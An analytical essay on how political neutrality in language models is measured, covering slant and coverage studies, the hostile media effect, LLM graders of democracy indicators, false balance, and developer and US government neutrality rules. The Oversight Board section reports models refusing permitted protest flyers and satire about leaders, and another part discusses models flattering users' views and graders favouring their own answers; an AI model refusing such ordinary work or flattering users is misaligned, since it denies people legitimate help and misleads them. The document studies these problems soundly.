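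Participants' positions also support dividing people by issue. Stray and colleagues found a general left–right axis, but positions on some issues, such as labour unions and the death penalty, were nearly unrelated to it. Most participants held a mix of liberal and conservative positions on their four issues. A Republican who supports unions might therefore see an anti-union answer as favouring the Republican Party and still disapprove of it. The slant study would record the first judgement, and the approval study would record the second.

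### Coverage of the range of views

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, ask how many of the reasonable views on a question an answer represents. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that public debate treats as reasonable. For each question,

coverage = number of viewpoints the answer represents / number of viewpoints in the window

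A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions.

The study had 1,208 American participants, 60 questions and eight models. Each participant was given three questions. For each question, they wrote down their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well each model's answer represented it, and voted on at least ten other participants' statements, saying whether they agreed with each. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4.

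They found six viewpoints on gun control. Suppose an answer covers only the view that laws should be stricter, which about 61% of participants held, and a mixed view that about 5% held. Its coverage is 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by its share of participants and gives this answer about 0.66.

The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on the unweighted measure. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any model covered it raises the score only to 0.69, so the models tended to miss the same views. On the weighted measure they averaged 0.48. An imaginary answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question would score 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher.

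Small groups make the unweighted score less reliable. Each question had about 60 participants, so a viewpoint held by 5% of them comes from about three people, yet it counts as much as the majority's. The models tested, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also old by now, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their scores with the slant study's on the seven models and 15 questions that both studies covered. Models with higher coverage tended to look more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality. OpenAI's o4-mini had the best coverage on these questions but ranked second most slanted in the slant study. A bland centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out most views. But with only seven models, chance would produce a correlation this strong more than a third of the time, so a general trade-off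 between neutrality and coverage remains unproven.

Stray and colleagues object that adding perspectives can only improve an OvertonScore, even if the answer becomes tedious or one group resents another's inclusion. Participants did rate whole answers, so someone who had trouble finding their own view in a long list might give a lower rating. But they rated whether the answer represented their view, so they had no direct way to object that it also represented someone else's.

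### The hostile media effect

All three rules depend on people recognising fair treatment. *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, a 1985 paper by Vallone, Ross and Lepper, gives a reason to doubt that they can. The researchers showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of American television news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut. They asked the students to rate the coverage on a scale from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in Israel's favour), with 5 meaning fair and impartial.

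| | Pro-Israeli students | Neutral students | Pro-Arab students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of students | 68 | 49 | 27 |
| Average rating of the coverage | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel they recalled as favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel they recalled as unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |

Each side thought the programmes favoured the other. Vallone and colleagues found two separate causes. The two sides recalled different content, as the last two rows show. They also judged the content by different standards, and still disagreed about bias after the researchers adjusted for what each side had recalled. People who believe the truth is almost entirely on their side will consider an even split of the arguments unfair.

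The effect makes the average slant rating depend on who takes part. If the two partisan groups count equally, the average is 4.8, almost exactly fair. If each partisan student counts equally, the average drops to 4.0 because most of them were pro-Israeli, and the same programmes look biased against Israel. An average near the midpoint can also mean that both sides feel mistreated.

The effect may account for some of the difference between the parties, but it doesn't explain the main result of the slant study. If it alone explained the ratings, Democrats would have seen a Republican slant. In the late-summer round, they saw less left-wing slant than Republicans did but still saw it in three of the five major models. Hiding which model wrote each answer also helps, since a model's reputation affects how people judge it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026)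 reports an experiment in which messages about ChatGPT's bias made both Democrats and Republicans more likely to think it was biased against their own party.

Maximum equal approval has a different weakness. It rewards the side that is harder to please. Suppose conservatives became more suspicious of AI and lowered their approval of every answer by 0.20. The balanced answer would then score 0.48 with conservatives and 0.69 with liberals, a gap of 0.21. The conservative argument would score 0.54 and 0.48, a gap of 0.06, so it would now count as the neutral answer under this rule, even though neither answer had changed.

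The averages in PARETO show no sign of such a difference. Conservatives gave 0.74 to arguments for their own side and 0.47 to arguments against it, and liberals gave 0.75 and 0.48. The two sides could still differ on a single issue. If liberals object less than conservatives to a balanced answer on abortion, equal approval would require giving the anti-abortion case more than half the space. Stray and colleagues could defend this as a compromise that keeps both sides using the same source, but someone who thinks fairness means equal space would call it giving in to intolerance.

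Coverage scores are less accurate when people overlook their own side's arguments. The share of references to Israel that the pro-Israeli students recalled as favourable was less than half the share that the pro-Arab students recalled. A committed reader might similarly miss the paragraph that states their view and mark that view as absent.

Using only neutral raters is not a simple solution. In the Beirut study, the neutral students' ratings were closer to the pro-Israeli group's, but Vallone and colleagues warn against concluding that this group was right. American opinion generally favoured Israel, so students who thought of themselves as neutral may have favoured it too without realising it. Only the less informed neutral students shared the pro-Israeli view of the coverage, while those who knew as much as the typical partisan were about midway between the two sides.

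### Is disagreement noise or information?

People who build training data for AI often ask several raters to judge each item, for example whether a comment is offensive, and keep the majority's label or the average. This treats dissent as error. Some of it is, because raters get tired, misread the text or click at random. Other raters answer insincerely. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) objects to crowdsourced ratings of bias partly because participants may give "expressive" answers, meant to send a partisan message.

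The opposing view is that a dissenting rater may have read the text carefully and judged it by different values. An answer that sharply divides raters can get the same average score as one they all find mediocre. Poole-Dayan and colleagues argue that training methods that average over diverse preferences turn genuine disagreement into a single stance. A statistical model that gives less weight to coders who disagree with the rest risks doing the same.

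Researchers can partly separate random error from real disagreement. Random errors should change when the same person rates the same answer again, and they should not correlate with raters' political positions. In PARETO, the disagreement clearly does correlate with them. Conservatives' approval differed by 0.27 depending on whether an answer argued for or against their side, whereas the effects of age, sex, ethnicity, employment and student status were generally small and mostly indistinguishable from zero. Averaging the two sides would therefore discard the main pattern in the data.

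Splitting people into groups doesn't settle how to treat disagreement within each group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that models may have missed the largest groups' views partly because members of those groups gave noisier ratings. People who held the same view did not always agree on whether an answer represented it. That disagreement could be noise, or the group could contain two viewpoints that the clustering failed to separate. Using more groups would preserve more of the disagreement but leave fewer people in each, making each group's average less certain.

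### Does approval reward flattery or vagueness?

Raters often prefer answers that agree with them, and Törnberg and Schimmel point out that training on human preferences plausibly teaches models to agree with users. In PARETO, when participants rated whether an answer was fair, balanced answers scored at most 2% lower on average than answers arguing for the participant's own side. Stray and colleagues treat this as good news because balance lowered ratings so little. The result also means that participants found an argument for their own side at least as fair as an answer that gave both sides.

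Maximum equal approval limits flattery by having both sides rate the same text, so an answer written to please one side usually loses approval from the other. This fails if a chatbot tailors its answers to each user's politics, because each side then approves of a text that the other never rates. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models' answers also cover fewer views once the user has revealed a belief.

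Hall is more hopeful in his essay for Free Systems. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers that scored as unslanted, so he concludes that Americans on the whole do not want an echo chamber. But clear writing, for example, can make an answer seem both good and unslanted. PARETO measures more directly how much appeal an answer loses by being balanced, because it assigned balanced and one-sided answers to people at random. Its participants preferred their own side's argument by a modest margin on average and by a large one on a few issues.

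Vagueness is a bigger problem for perceived slant. When models in the slant study were told to be neutral, their answers used more words such as "complex" and "balance", and people saw less slant in them. People also rated these answers as better and more trustworthy, so the answers were not simply empty. Still, a model could lower its slant score by saying less. Coverage partly guards against this, because people are unlikely to feel represented by an answer that never states their view.

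Maximum equal approval protects against thin answers only if a better answer is among those tested. Participants did notice thin answers, and complained of oversimplification in 45% of the balanced answers they strongly disliked. They praised 88% of the balanced answers they liked for a respectful, neutral tone, but only 3% for evidence. The 150-word limit probably explains some of this. A longer answer with better evidence might have won more approval, but the study didn't test one.

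Approval also does not guarantee that an answer is accurate. Hall calls neutrality "not a panacea" and says that some facts and principles may have to outweigh how slanted an answer seems. Stray and colleagues chose issues that depend on values, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, and left out purely factual questions, such as whether the climate is changing. They hypothesise that their rule will still encourage accuracy, because each side will object to misleading claims from the other, but their study did not test this. The hypothesis is plausible for falsehoods that help one side, but both sides may approve of an error they share.

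### When two groups hide a third

Stray and colleagues made every participant choose one of two positions on each issue. Suppose 100 people rate two answers about abortion. Forty want it legal in nearly all cases, 40 want it illegal in nearly all cases, and 20 want it legal early in pregnancy and illegal later. When forced to choose a side, the 20 split evenly.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
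| Approval from the 40 who want it legal | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Approval from the 40 who want it illegal | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Approval from the 20 in between | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Average for each of the two sides | 0.68 | 0.64 |

Maximum equal approval selects Answer A, which scores higher with both sides, although a fifth of the people strongly disapprove of it. If these 20 people counted as a third group and the rule maximised the lowest of the three groups' scores, it would select Answer B. A coverage score would also show the problem, but only if the clustering found the third group.

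Stray and colleagues acknowledge that using two sides is a simplification and say their definition extends to more. To choose the sides, they suggest a clustering method that selects k positions to represent n people and guarantees fair representation to any like-minded group of at least n/k people. With two positions, only a group with at least half the population has this guarantee. The 20 people in the example would need at least five positions to have it. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* avoids choosing groups in advance by checking whether models' answers cover the full range of human responses.

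Someone must still decide how small a group can be before an answer can leave out its views. Stray and colleagues compare this to Wikipedia's problem of deciding which views are too marginal to include, and note that an answer listing every position would be overwhelmingly long. They propose deciding by how many people hold a view, regardless of how plausible it seems in the abstract. This test would include a popular conspiracy theory and exclude a sound argument that only a few specialists accept.

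## Can language models rate contested political matters reliably?

Recruiting thousands of human raters for every new model takes time and money, so developers often use another language model as the grader. Democracy researchers have also tried replacing human raters with language models, and comparing those models' ratings with those of V-Dem's experts shows some of what can go wrong.

### Models as democracy coders

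In *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, Nils Weidmann, Mats Faulborn and David García had two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, answer V-Dem's questions about 171 countries for the year 2023. The models received V-Dem's wording but no documents or examples. A 2025 preprint used 54 indicators, and the version published in 2026 uses 53. The exercise cost less than €150, while human coders would probably have cost tens of thousands of euros.

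The correlation between a model's ratings and V-Dem's scores across all of a country's indicators averaged 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for Llama. Both models' ratings therefore gave a fair picture of what each country does well and badly. Differences in scale account for some of the correlation, because some indicators run from 0 to 3 and others from 0 to 4.

GPT-4o's scores were also 0.28 lower than the experts' on average, and it underrated about 80% of countries relative to them. Llama's scores averaged 0.5 higher than the experts', and it overrated 97% of countries. Both models matched V-Dem almost perfectly where the experts agreed, but the gaps grew where the experts disagreed. According to the preprint, the experts disagree mostly about poorer and less democratic countries. Their ratings had an average standard deviation of about 0.25 for Denmark and 1.25 for Rwanda.

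Weidmann and colleagues call these leanings "attitudes", but ordinary differences in strictness could produce much the same pattern. Strict and lenient coders both give Denmark top marks because it is far above most thresholds, but they give different marks to a country near a threshold. V-Dem's measurement model could correct for this, and Weidmann and colleagues suggest it might be easier to use with language models than with people, because each language model rates every country. Researchers would still need human ratings to decide how strict the scale should be.

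Averaging the two models' scores reduced the mean difference from V-Dem to about 0.1, the midpoint of their individual differences of −0.28 and +0.5. If both models had been pessimistic, their average would have been too. A mean difference near zero can also hide errors, since a score one point too high on press freedom cancels a score one point too low on party bans.

### Do newer models do better?

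In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) repeated the exercise in October 2026 with three newer models. GPT-6 Luna is a low-cost OpenAI model, Qwen3.8-27B is an open-weight model, and JEV, from TypeSafe, returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The average correlation with V-Dem was 0.68 for JEV, 0.63 for Luna and 0.59 for Qwen. Their recalculated figure for GPT-4o was also 0.63, so Luna did no better than a 2024 model, but they did not test the strongest current models.

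The newer models even had an advantage, because V-Dem published its 2023 scores before they were trained but after GPT-4o and Llama were. Some of their agreement with V-Dem may therefore come from memorised scores. They clearly hadn't memorised the whole dataset, or the correlations would be close to 1, but they may still have learned some scores from articles that quote them.

All the models did worse on scores that had changed since the previous year. If 5% of scores change in a year, a coder who repeats last year's scores will be right 95% of the time but miss every change, including those caused by coups and crackdowns. High overall agreement is therefore weak evidence that a model would detect a democracy's decline.

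These tests measured recall, since the models were given only a country's name. A grader of chatbot answers is given the text to be rated, and models tend to do better on such tasks. When Denney and DiGiuseppe had Luna rate British party manifestos, its scores correlated with experts' at 0.98 on economic policy and 0.95 on social policy. However, each score averages hundreds of sentences, so many errors could cancel out in a way they can't when a grader compares two short essays.

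Accuracy can also fall sharply on new material. JEV classified tweets by whether they presented content moderation as a problem, and it matched trained coders on 92% of tweets in a sample from 2021. In a sample from 2023, only 5 of 166 tweets presented moderation as a problem. JEV found all five but wrongly flagged about 64 others, so its accuracy was 61%. Answering "no" for every tweet would have been 97% accurate. Denney and DiGiuseppe had to reconstruct the coders' instructions, which may explain some of the errors.

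A model's stated confidence could show which verdicts need a second look, but only if it is calibrated. This means that answers given with 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. Denney and DiGiuseppe group answers by stated probability and calculate

calibration error = average of |stated probability − share correct|, weighted by group size

When each question was asked only once, Luna's error was larger than JEV's on all eight tasks that involved reading a text. When Luna judged which of two parties was more right-wing, 74% of its probabilities were below 1% or above 99%, compared with 16% of Qwen's. Overconfidence like this would matter in Anthropic's test, which passes or fails each pair based on the grader's stated probability. If the grader gives borderline pairs probabilities near 0% or 100%, nobody can use those probabilities to identify which pairs are borderline.

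### Why models can be wrong together

Songhori (2026) asked models for a much broader judgement in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*. In *The Narrow Corridor*, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty depends on a balance between the power of the state and the power of society. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored both powers from 0 to 10 for 12 countries, usually decade by decade, after listing the main events of each period. The exercise cost about $15.

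Songhori measured how far the models agreed about changes from one period to the next, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was roughly 0.7 for both powers, about the level at which researchers usually accept tentative conclusions, but only 0.16 for the power of the Indian state.

Claude's scores agreed less closely with V-Dem's. For British society, the correlation was 0.70 for levels but only 0.21 for changes. For state power, the correlation of changes was close to zero in many countries, partly because the V-Dem indicator measures control of territory, which hardly varies in established states.

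Most countries ended up where Acemoglu and Robinson's book puts them, but the scoring prompt names the book, so a model can get a case right by remembering the book's conclusion. Claude's transcript for Britain in 1829–1838 even mentions that Acemoglu and Robinson use the period as an example of balanced growth. However, the models placed Zambia among the balanced countries by 2020, although Songhori had classed it in advance as a state that exists mostly on paper. This suggests that the scores didn't come only from recall.

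Songhori warns that models trained on overlapping data can agree because they share a bias. If most of them learned about a country from the same English-language newspapers, they may all repeat the newspapers' mistakes. Giving every model the same rubric adds to the agreement, because a badly chosen criterion skews all their ratings in the same direction. Developers also train models towards similar ideas of a good answer, so several models may rate the same polished, hedged style highly.

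Another of Denney and DiGiuseppe's replications fits this worry. Seven models judged which of two survey answers showed more knowledge of interest rates. Each model agreed with the majority of the other six on 87% to 95% of pairs, but with well-informed people on only 74% to 82%. The gap overstates the problem, because a majority verdict is steadier than one person's judgement and the people disagreed with one another. But it shows that agreement among models can be a poor guide to agreement with people.

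Adding more models removes only the errors they do not share. If s is the typical size of the shared error and o is the typical size of each model's own error, the average of n models has a typical error of

√(s² + o²/n)

Suppose the error that all the models share has a typical size of s = 0.3, and the independent error that each model adds has a typical size of o = 0.4. One model's typical total error is then 0.5. Averaging the ratings of four models reduces it to 0.36, but averaging even a hundred cannot reduce it below 0.30, because the shared error remains. Comparison with a model trained on different material might reveal that shared error.

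### What does unequal criticism of leaders show?

A model can grade reliably when the question is narrow enough. For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. The Board is an independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about five places that tolerate criticism of the authorities (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States) and 34% of requests about five that punish it (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey).

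The averages combine models that behaved very differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of requests about the permissive places and 59% of those about the restrictive ones. For Llama 4 Maverick, the figures were 0% and 30%. Grok 4 Fast refused none. For several other models, the figures in the report's text conflict with those in one of its tables.

Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026) describes the results as a contrast with "Western" leaders, but Chile, Japan and Taiwan are also in the permissive group.

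Unequal criticism of leaders is not in itself evidence of bias, because a model that assesses one leader more harshly may be responding to a worse record. But the Board's main result is that models refuse more often to criticise rulers who jail their critics. Those rulers give people more to criticise, so their records can't justify the additional refusals.

Concern for the user's safety is a better defence. The flyer prompt begins "There is a protest in" and names the place, so a model could reasonably assume that the user is there and might be arrested. But safety doesn't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, where criticism is legal, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. The model also sometimes said that it makes no protest flyers about any political leader, yet it made all five requested about Donald Trump. The Oversight Board says it can't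 determine the causes, which could include training data, safety training or deliberate restrictions.

The Board also asked for yes-or-no opinions. Models that answered were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments, but also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive ones. The Board counts both kinds of answer as favourable to the government. Of the 232 answers that rejected protest against restrictive governments, 57% mentioned "risk" in their rationales, compared with 12% of the 145 such answers about permissive ones. It is misleading to count a warning that protest is dangerous as a favourable opinion of the government.

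The Board used a small language model to identify refusals among 13,524 answers, with separate written criteria for each type of request. To check the model, two people independently labelled each of 390 other answers without seeing its labels, and the group resolved any disagreements. The model matched the final labels 97% of the time, wrongly marking five answers as refusals and missing five real ones. That error rate is far too low to explain a 20-point gap. The results still depended on the definition of refusal, which included answers to yes-or-no questions that gave both sides equal space, though a different test might score those same answers highly for balance.

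### When a developer's model grades its own answers

It is much easier to judge whether a model refused than whether it argued equally well for both sides. Anthropic uses Claude to make the second, harder judgement about Claude's own answers. Critics can object that the company wrote the standard, trained the model to meet it and supplied the judge, so a blind spot in its idea of fairness could affect all three. Claude might also favour answers written in its own style.

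Anthropic can reply that OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with Anthropic's Claude grader on 92% of pairs. The test's design also offers some protection. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so a bias toward Claude's style should help both equally and not favour either political side. The bias could still lead the grader to overlook differences between Claude's answers that it would notice in another model's. The reply is a convincing answer to concerns about crude favouritism, but a much weaker one to concerns about assumptions that Claude and GPT-5 share.

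Agreement rates do not measure favouritism directly. A more direct test has two models, A and B, grade both their own answers and each other's:

self-preference = (A's score for A − A's score for B) − (B's score for A − B's score for B)

Suppose model A scores its own answers 95 and model B's 89, while B scores A's answers 92 and its own 93. A's lead is 6 points by A's scores and −1 by B's, so together the two graders favour their own answers by 6 − (−1) = 7 points. Working out how much of this comes from each grader requires human ratings.

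A grader's partisan leaning needs a separate test. Testers cannot hide an essay's political side from the grader, because the content reveals it, as in an essay on gun control. Partisan bias is a realistic concern, since Chen and colleagues found that most models became less likely to support a motion when the prompt attributed it to a right-wing party. To check for it, testers can remove the evidence from liberal and conservative essays and see whether the grader prefers the originals. If it does so for 90% of liberal essays but only 70% of conservative ones, it will miss some cases in which conservatives get worse help. This check works even if people disagree about neutrality, as long as they accept that removing good evidence makes an essay worse.

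### Checks before trusting a grader

Before a grader's scores carry much weight, testers should also publish the results of several simpler checks:

- **Repetition.** The grader should give the same verdict when it sees the same pair again. JEV did so in 98.6% of repeated comparisons in the interest-rate study.
- **Order.** The verdict should not depend on which answer comes first. Swapping the order changed JEV's choice in 8.8% of pairs. The rate was 37% when JEV gave its choice a probability below 0.5, and zero when the probability was above 0.95.
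- **Other graders.** Models from several developers should grade the same answers, and testers should report each grader's results as well as the average.
- **Human judgement.** People should label a fresh sample of answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. The sample should cover the topics, languages and models in the test, because accuracy on one set of texts may not carry over to another.
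- **Updates.** Testers should repeat the checks whenever the grader or its instructions change.

The check against human judgement needs the most care, because the people who label the sample may lean to one side. A grader that matches liberal raters on 88% of pairs and conservative raters on 64% averages 76% agreement, the same as a grader that matches both groups on 76%. Testers should therefore recruit raters from both sides and report the grader's agreement with each group separately.

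## When is equal treatment of two sides the wrong standard?

A grader can match the ratings of people from both parties and still reward bad answers if its instructions require equal treatment where the evidence is unequal. Suppose users ask a model whether human activity is the main cause of recent global warming, whether the government should keep the death penalty, and whether Singapore's last general election was fair.

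On global warming, giving each side equal space would misrepresent the evidence, which overwhelmingly supports one side. The model can still treat people equally by answering a doubter and an activist in the same tone and holding both to the same standard of evidence. Equal treatment is harder when a test asks for an essay on each side. If the grader expects both essays to be equally well supported, the model can comply only by overstating the evidence for the weaker case or omitting some of the evidence for the stronger one.

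Equal treatment suits the death penalty much better. Someone who thinks murderers deserve to die and someone who thinks the state should never kill prisoners may agree on every fact. But the debate also includes factual questions, such as whether executions deter murder, and the two sides' answers may not be equally well supported.

The question of whether an election was fair has to be split up. It is a matter of fact whether officials counted the votes honestly and whether opposition candidates could campaign. How much an unequal press should count against an election depends partly on what "fair" means. A model can answer the factual parts plainly and explain the disagreement about the rest, though a user who wanted a yes or no may find this evasive.

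### False balance

Fisher and colleagues warn that presenting opposing views equally can lead to "both-sidesism", in which a weak view looks as credible as a strong one. They add that information quality may differ between political viewpoints, so a model required to balance them may have to include misinformation.

The best-known evidence comes from news coverage of climate change. In 2004 Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff published a study of four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. Just over half of the articles they sampled gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to global warming and the view that natural changes explained it, although climate scientists were much less divided.

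Counting articles doesn't measure their effect on what readers believe. The psychologist Derek Koehler tested the effect of two-sided comments in experiments published in 2016. All participants saw how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue, and some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at telling issues with a strong consensus from issues without one, even though they had seen the counts. If chatbot users react similarly, adding a sentence about the consensus to a two-sided answer will not fully correct the impression that experts are divided.

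A model could instead give each view space in proportion to its support, but someone would still have to decide whose opinion counts. If 95% of specialists accept a claim, the doubters get 15 words of a 300-word answer. If 40% of the public doubts the same claim and the model goes by public opinion, the doubters get 120 words.

### Calling a question settled

The opposing objection is that people often call a question settled to win the argument. Someone can raise this objection and still accept that many questions are settled. They worry that the label gets extended to related questions that are not. For example, it is a scientific finding that humans are warming the planet, but supporting a carbon tax also requires a judgement about who should bear the costs. A campaigner who treats both as settled can accuse opponents of the tax of denying the science.

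Expert agreement can also be premature. Most of the V-Dem coders surveyed in 2024 thought democracy had declined worldwide. A model that treated this as a consensus would have left out Little and Meng's evidence that electoral competition had held up.

If models present two sides whenever the main parties disagree, a party that loses an honest election can get the result treated as an open question just by denying it. Partisans can also exploit a rule that models repeat whatever recognised experts agree on, because whoever chooses the experts can get a question treated as settled when it should stay open. Giving the evidence along with the conclusion helps with both problems, because readers can check a reason more easily than a claim of consensus.

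### Neutrality of aim, effect and justification

Philosophers distinguish three kinds of neutrality. Neutrality of aim means not intending to help one side. Fisher and colleagues quote John Rawls's version, in which the state may do nothing "intended to favor or promote" one comprehensive view of life over another. Neutrality of effect means that an action gives neither side an advantage over the other. Neutrality of justification means justifying an action without assuming that one side's idea of a good life is better.

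Suppose a losing party claims fraud, and a model tells a user that recounts and court cases found none. The developer may not want to hurt that party, and supporters of any party could accept a rule that the model reports what recounts and courts have found. The answer is therefore neutral in aim and justification, but it still damages the party's case. Accurate answers to political questions usually help somebody, so neutrality of effect is a poor standard for factual requests. That standard is more attractive for value questions, where a developer has less excuse for moving millions of users in one direction.

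Tests of language models measure outputs, which are weak evidence of anyone's aims. Neutrality of justification is easier to examine if the developer publishes its rules and its reasons for them. Fisher and colleagues grant that this kind of neutrality may be achievable, provided people accept that it rests on particular values such as tolerance.

### Approximating neutrality

Besides their arguments about moderate positions and silence, Fisher and colleagues give two more reasons why full neutrality is impossible. The first is that the ideal of neutrality favours tolerance and civility, values that some people reject. The second is technical. Models learn from biased text and biased human ratings, and their answers vary by chance, so a model that is neutral on average can still lean in a particular answer. Fisher and colleagues therefore propose eight ways to approximate neutrality.

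| Technique | What happens | A cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users may miss things they need, such as what their rights are |
| Avoidance | The model gives related facts without answering | Stating the current budget can look like endorsing it |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents every reasonable view | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
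| Output transparency | The model takes a side and labels the answer as biased | The answer can still sway users |
| Uniform neutrality | The model answers alike whoever is asking | Users get no personal advice, for example on candidates |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's own leaning | Users meet fewer opposing views |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known biases | The biases remain |
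| Neutrality through diversity | Models with different leanings compete | Users must know the leanings and compare answers |

The difficulty with calling all of these approximations is that they do not approach the same thing. Fisher and colleagues define uniform neutrality as

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

where M is the model, x is the request, and K and L are two sets of information about the user. The answer should be about the same in both cases. Reflective neutrality instead gives each user a model that shares that user's bias. When a conservative and a liberal ask the same question, uniform neutrality requires similar answers and reflective neutrality requires different ones, so a developer that moves towards one moves away from the other. Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality comes in degrees doesn't help here, because a degree needs a scale and these techniques use different ones.

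The list makes more sense if each technique serves a particular reason for wanting neutrality. Fisher and colleagues mention respect for people's autonomy, equal respect for their viewpoints, and uncertainty about which viewpoint is best. Mirroring a user's politics might respect that user's choices, but it doesn't address the possibility that the user is wrong. On this reading, the impossibility of full neutrality matters less than it first seems, since a developer can state its purpose and testers can check how well it succeeds. The technical argument against full neutrality is also weaker than the philosophical one, because chance variation makes a perfect record unlikely but doesn't prevent a developer from making the remaining bias very small.

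Fisher and colleagues also tried their framework on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and Llama 3.3, which are now old models. They chose a desired kind of answer for each type of question and called those choices subjective. For ordinary political opinions, they wanted several viewpoints or a labelled bias, but for 48 statements based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, they wanted a direct answer.

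GPT-4o directly answered 64.6% of the questions about rights. Claude presented several viewpoints on 68.8% of them and avoided another 16.7%, so by the researchers' standard it hedged unnecessarily. But as well as slavery and torture, the Declaration covers paid holidays and social security, and political parties still argue about how much of these the state should guarantee. Someone who sees those as open questions would call some of Claude's answers correct.

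Fisher and colleagues' flowchart for choosing a technique is also hard to apply to some factual questions. "Where can I vote?" is easy to classify, but they concede that "Is climate change caused by human activity?" is harder, because people can interpret the flowchart's questions differently.

### Where developers draw the line

OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) describes objectivity as ChatGPT's starting point, especially on topics that divide people by politics, culture or ideology. The stated goal is to help users explore multiple perspectives on these topics rather than give them a single answer. Read literally, this goal applies to global warming, because people have competing political views on it.

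Other rules in the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, limit that reading. The 2025 version summarised in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* had separate rules to assume an objective point of view, to present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum, and not to lie. The ban on lying rules out false statements, but a model can still balance two sides in a misleading way using only true statements.

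Anthropic draws the line more explicitly in its January 2026 constitution for Claude. Anthropic asks Claude to be reticent mainly on questions where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is truly ambiguous, such as the ethics of abortion. It also says that even-handedness does not justify false balance, and that where the evidence is clear, as it is for the shape of the earth, Claude should generally say so plainly.

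Anthropic's rule does not require balance just because a dispute exists. This is an improvement, but almost nobody would misclassify the two examples. When the losers of an election dispute its fairness, whether the rule requires balance depends on what counts as "reasonable" and "clear", and the people in the dispute disagree about that.

OpenAI hesitates to train models to obey only the instructions it thinks are good for society because, according to its *Our approach to the Model Spec*, that would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a good reason to be cautious about values, but a much weaker reason to be vague about facts.

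### A definition written by one side

The US government has also written a definition, and it can enforce it through contracts. On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which appears in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Under the order, agencies may buy only language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles":

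- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

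The order's account of DEI includes distorting facts about race or sex, which is a fault under almost any definition of accuracy. It also includes "incorporation of concepts" such as systemic racism, unconscious bias, intersectionality and "transgenderism", although some of these concepts contain claims that researchers can investigate, such as whether employers treat applicants differently by race. The order names no dogma associated with the right.

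Its requirements are milder than its title suggests. The ban on intentionally encoding judgements covers only what developers intend, so a slant that a model picks up from its training data would not obviously break it. Sellers may also meet the second principle by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or evaluations, so a model with an openly declared leaning could qualify. This kind of disclosure closely resembles Fisher and colleagues' system transparency.

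Supporters can make a good case for such an order. Trump says the government should be hesitant to regulate private models, but he distinguishes this from spending public money on models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. One of his examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images. People who don't share his politics can also see that those images are inaccurate. Supporters can also point out that in the 2025 slant study, both Democrats and Republicans saw most companies' models as leaning left. If most of the existing slant is in one direction, a rule against it will mostly affect one side.

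Trump was less measured when he signed the order, saying Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025).

Brookings asks what freedom from "ideological dogmas such as DEI" means in practice, since it surely can't mean that algorithms must favour discrimination. The two principles can also conflict. If a federal employee asks what research has found about unconscious bias, the first principle requires an accurate summary. But a seller that has seen unconscious bias on a list of ideological distortions may prefer its model to say little. The order does not explain how to tell a research finding from a dogma, though supporters can reply that it targets ideology that nobody asked for.

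One way to separate the general rule from its politics is to replace "DEI" with a dogma of the right, such as "nativism", and change nothing else. Many critics would probably still object to the rule itself, because officials could abuse the word "dogma". Anyone who changed their mind after the swap, whether they had first opposed the rule or supported it, was responding to the example.

### From the order to the contracts

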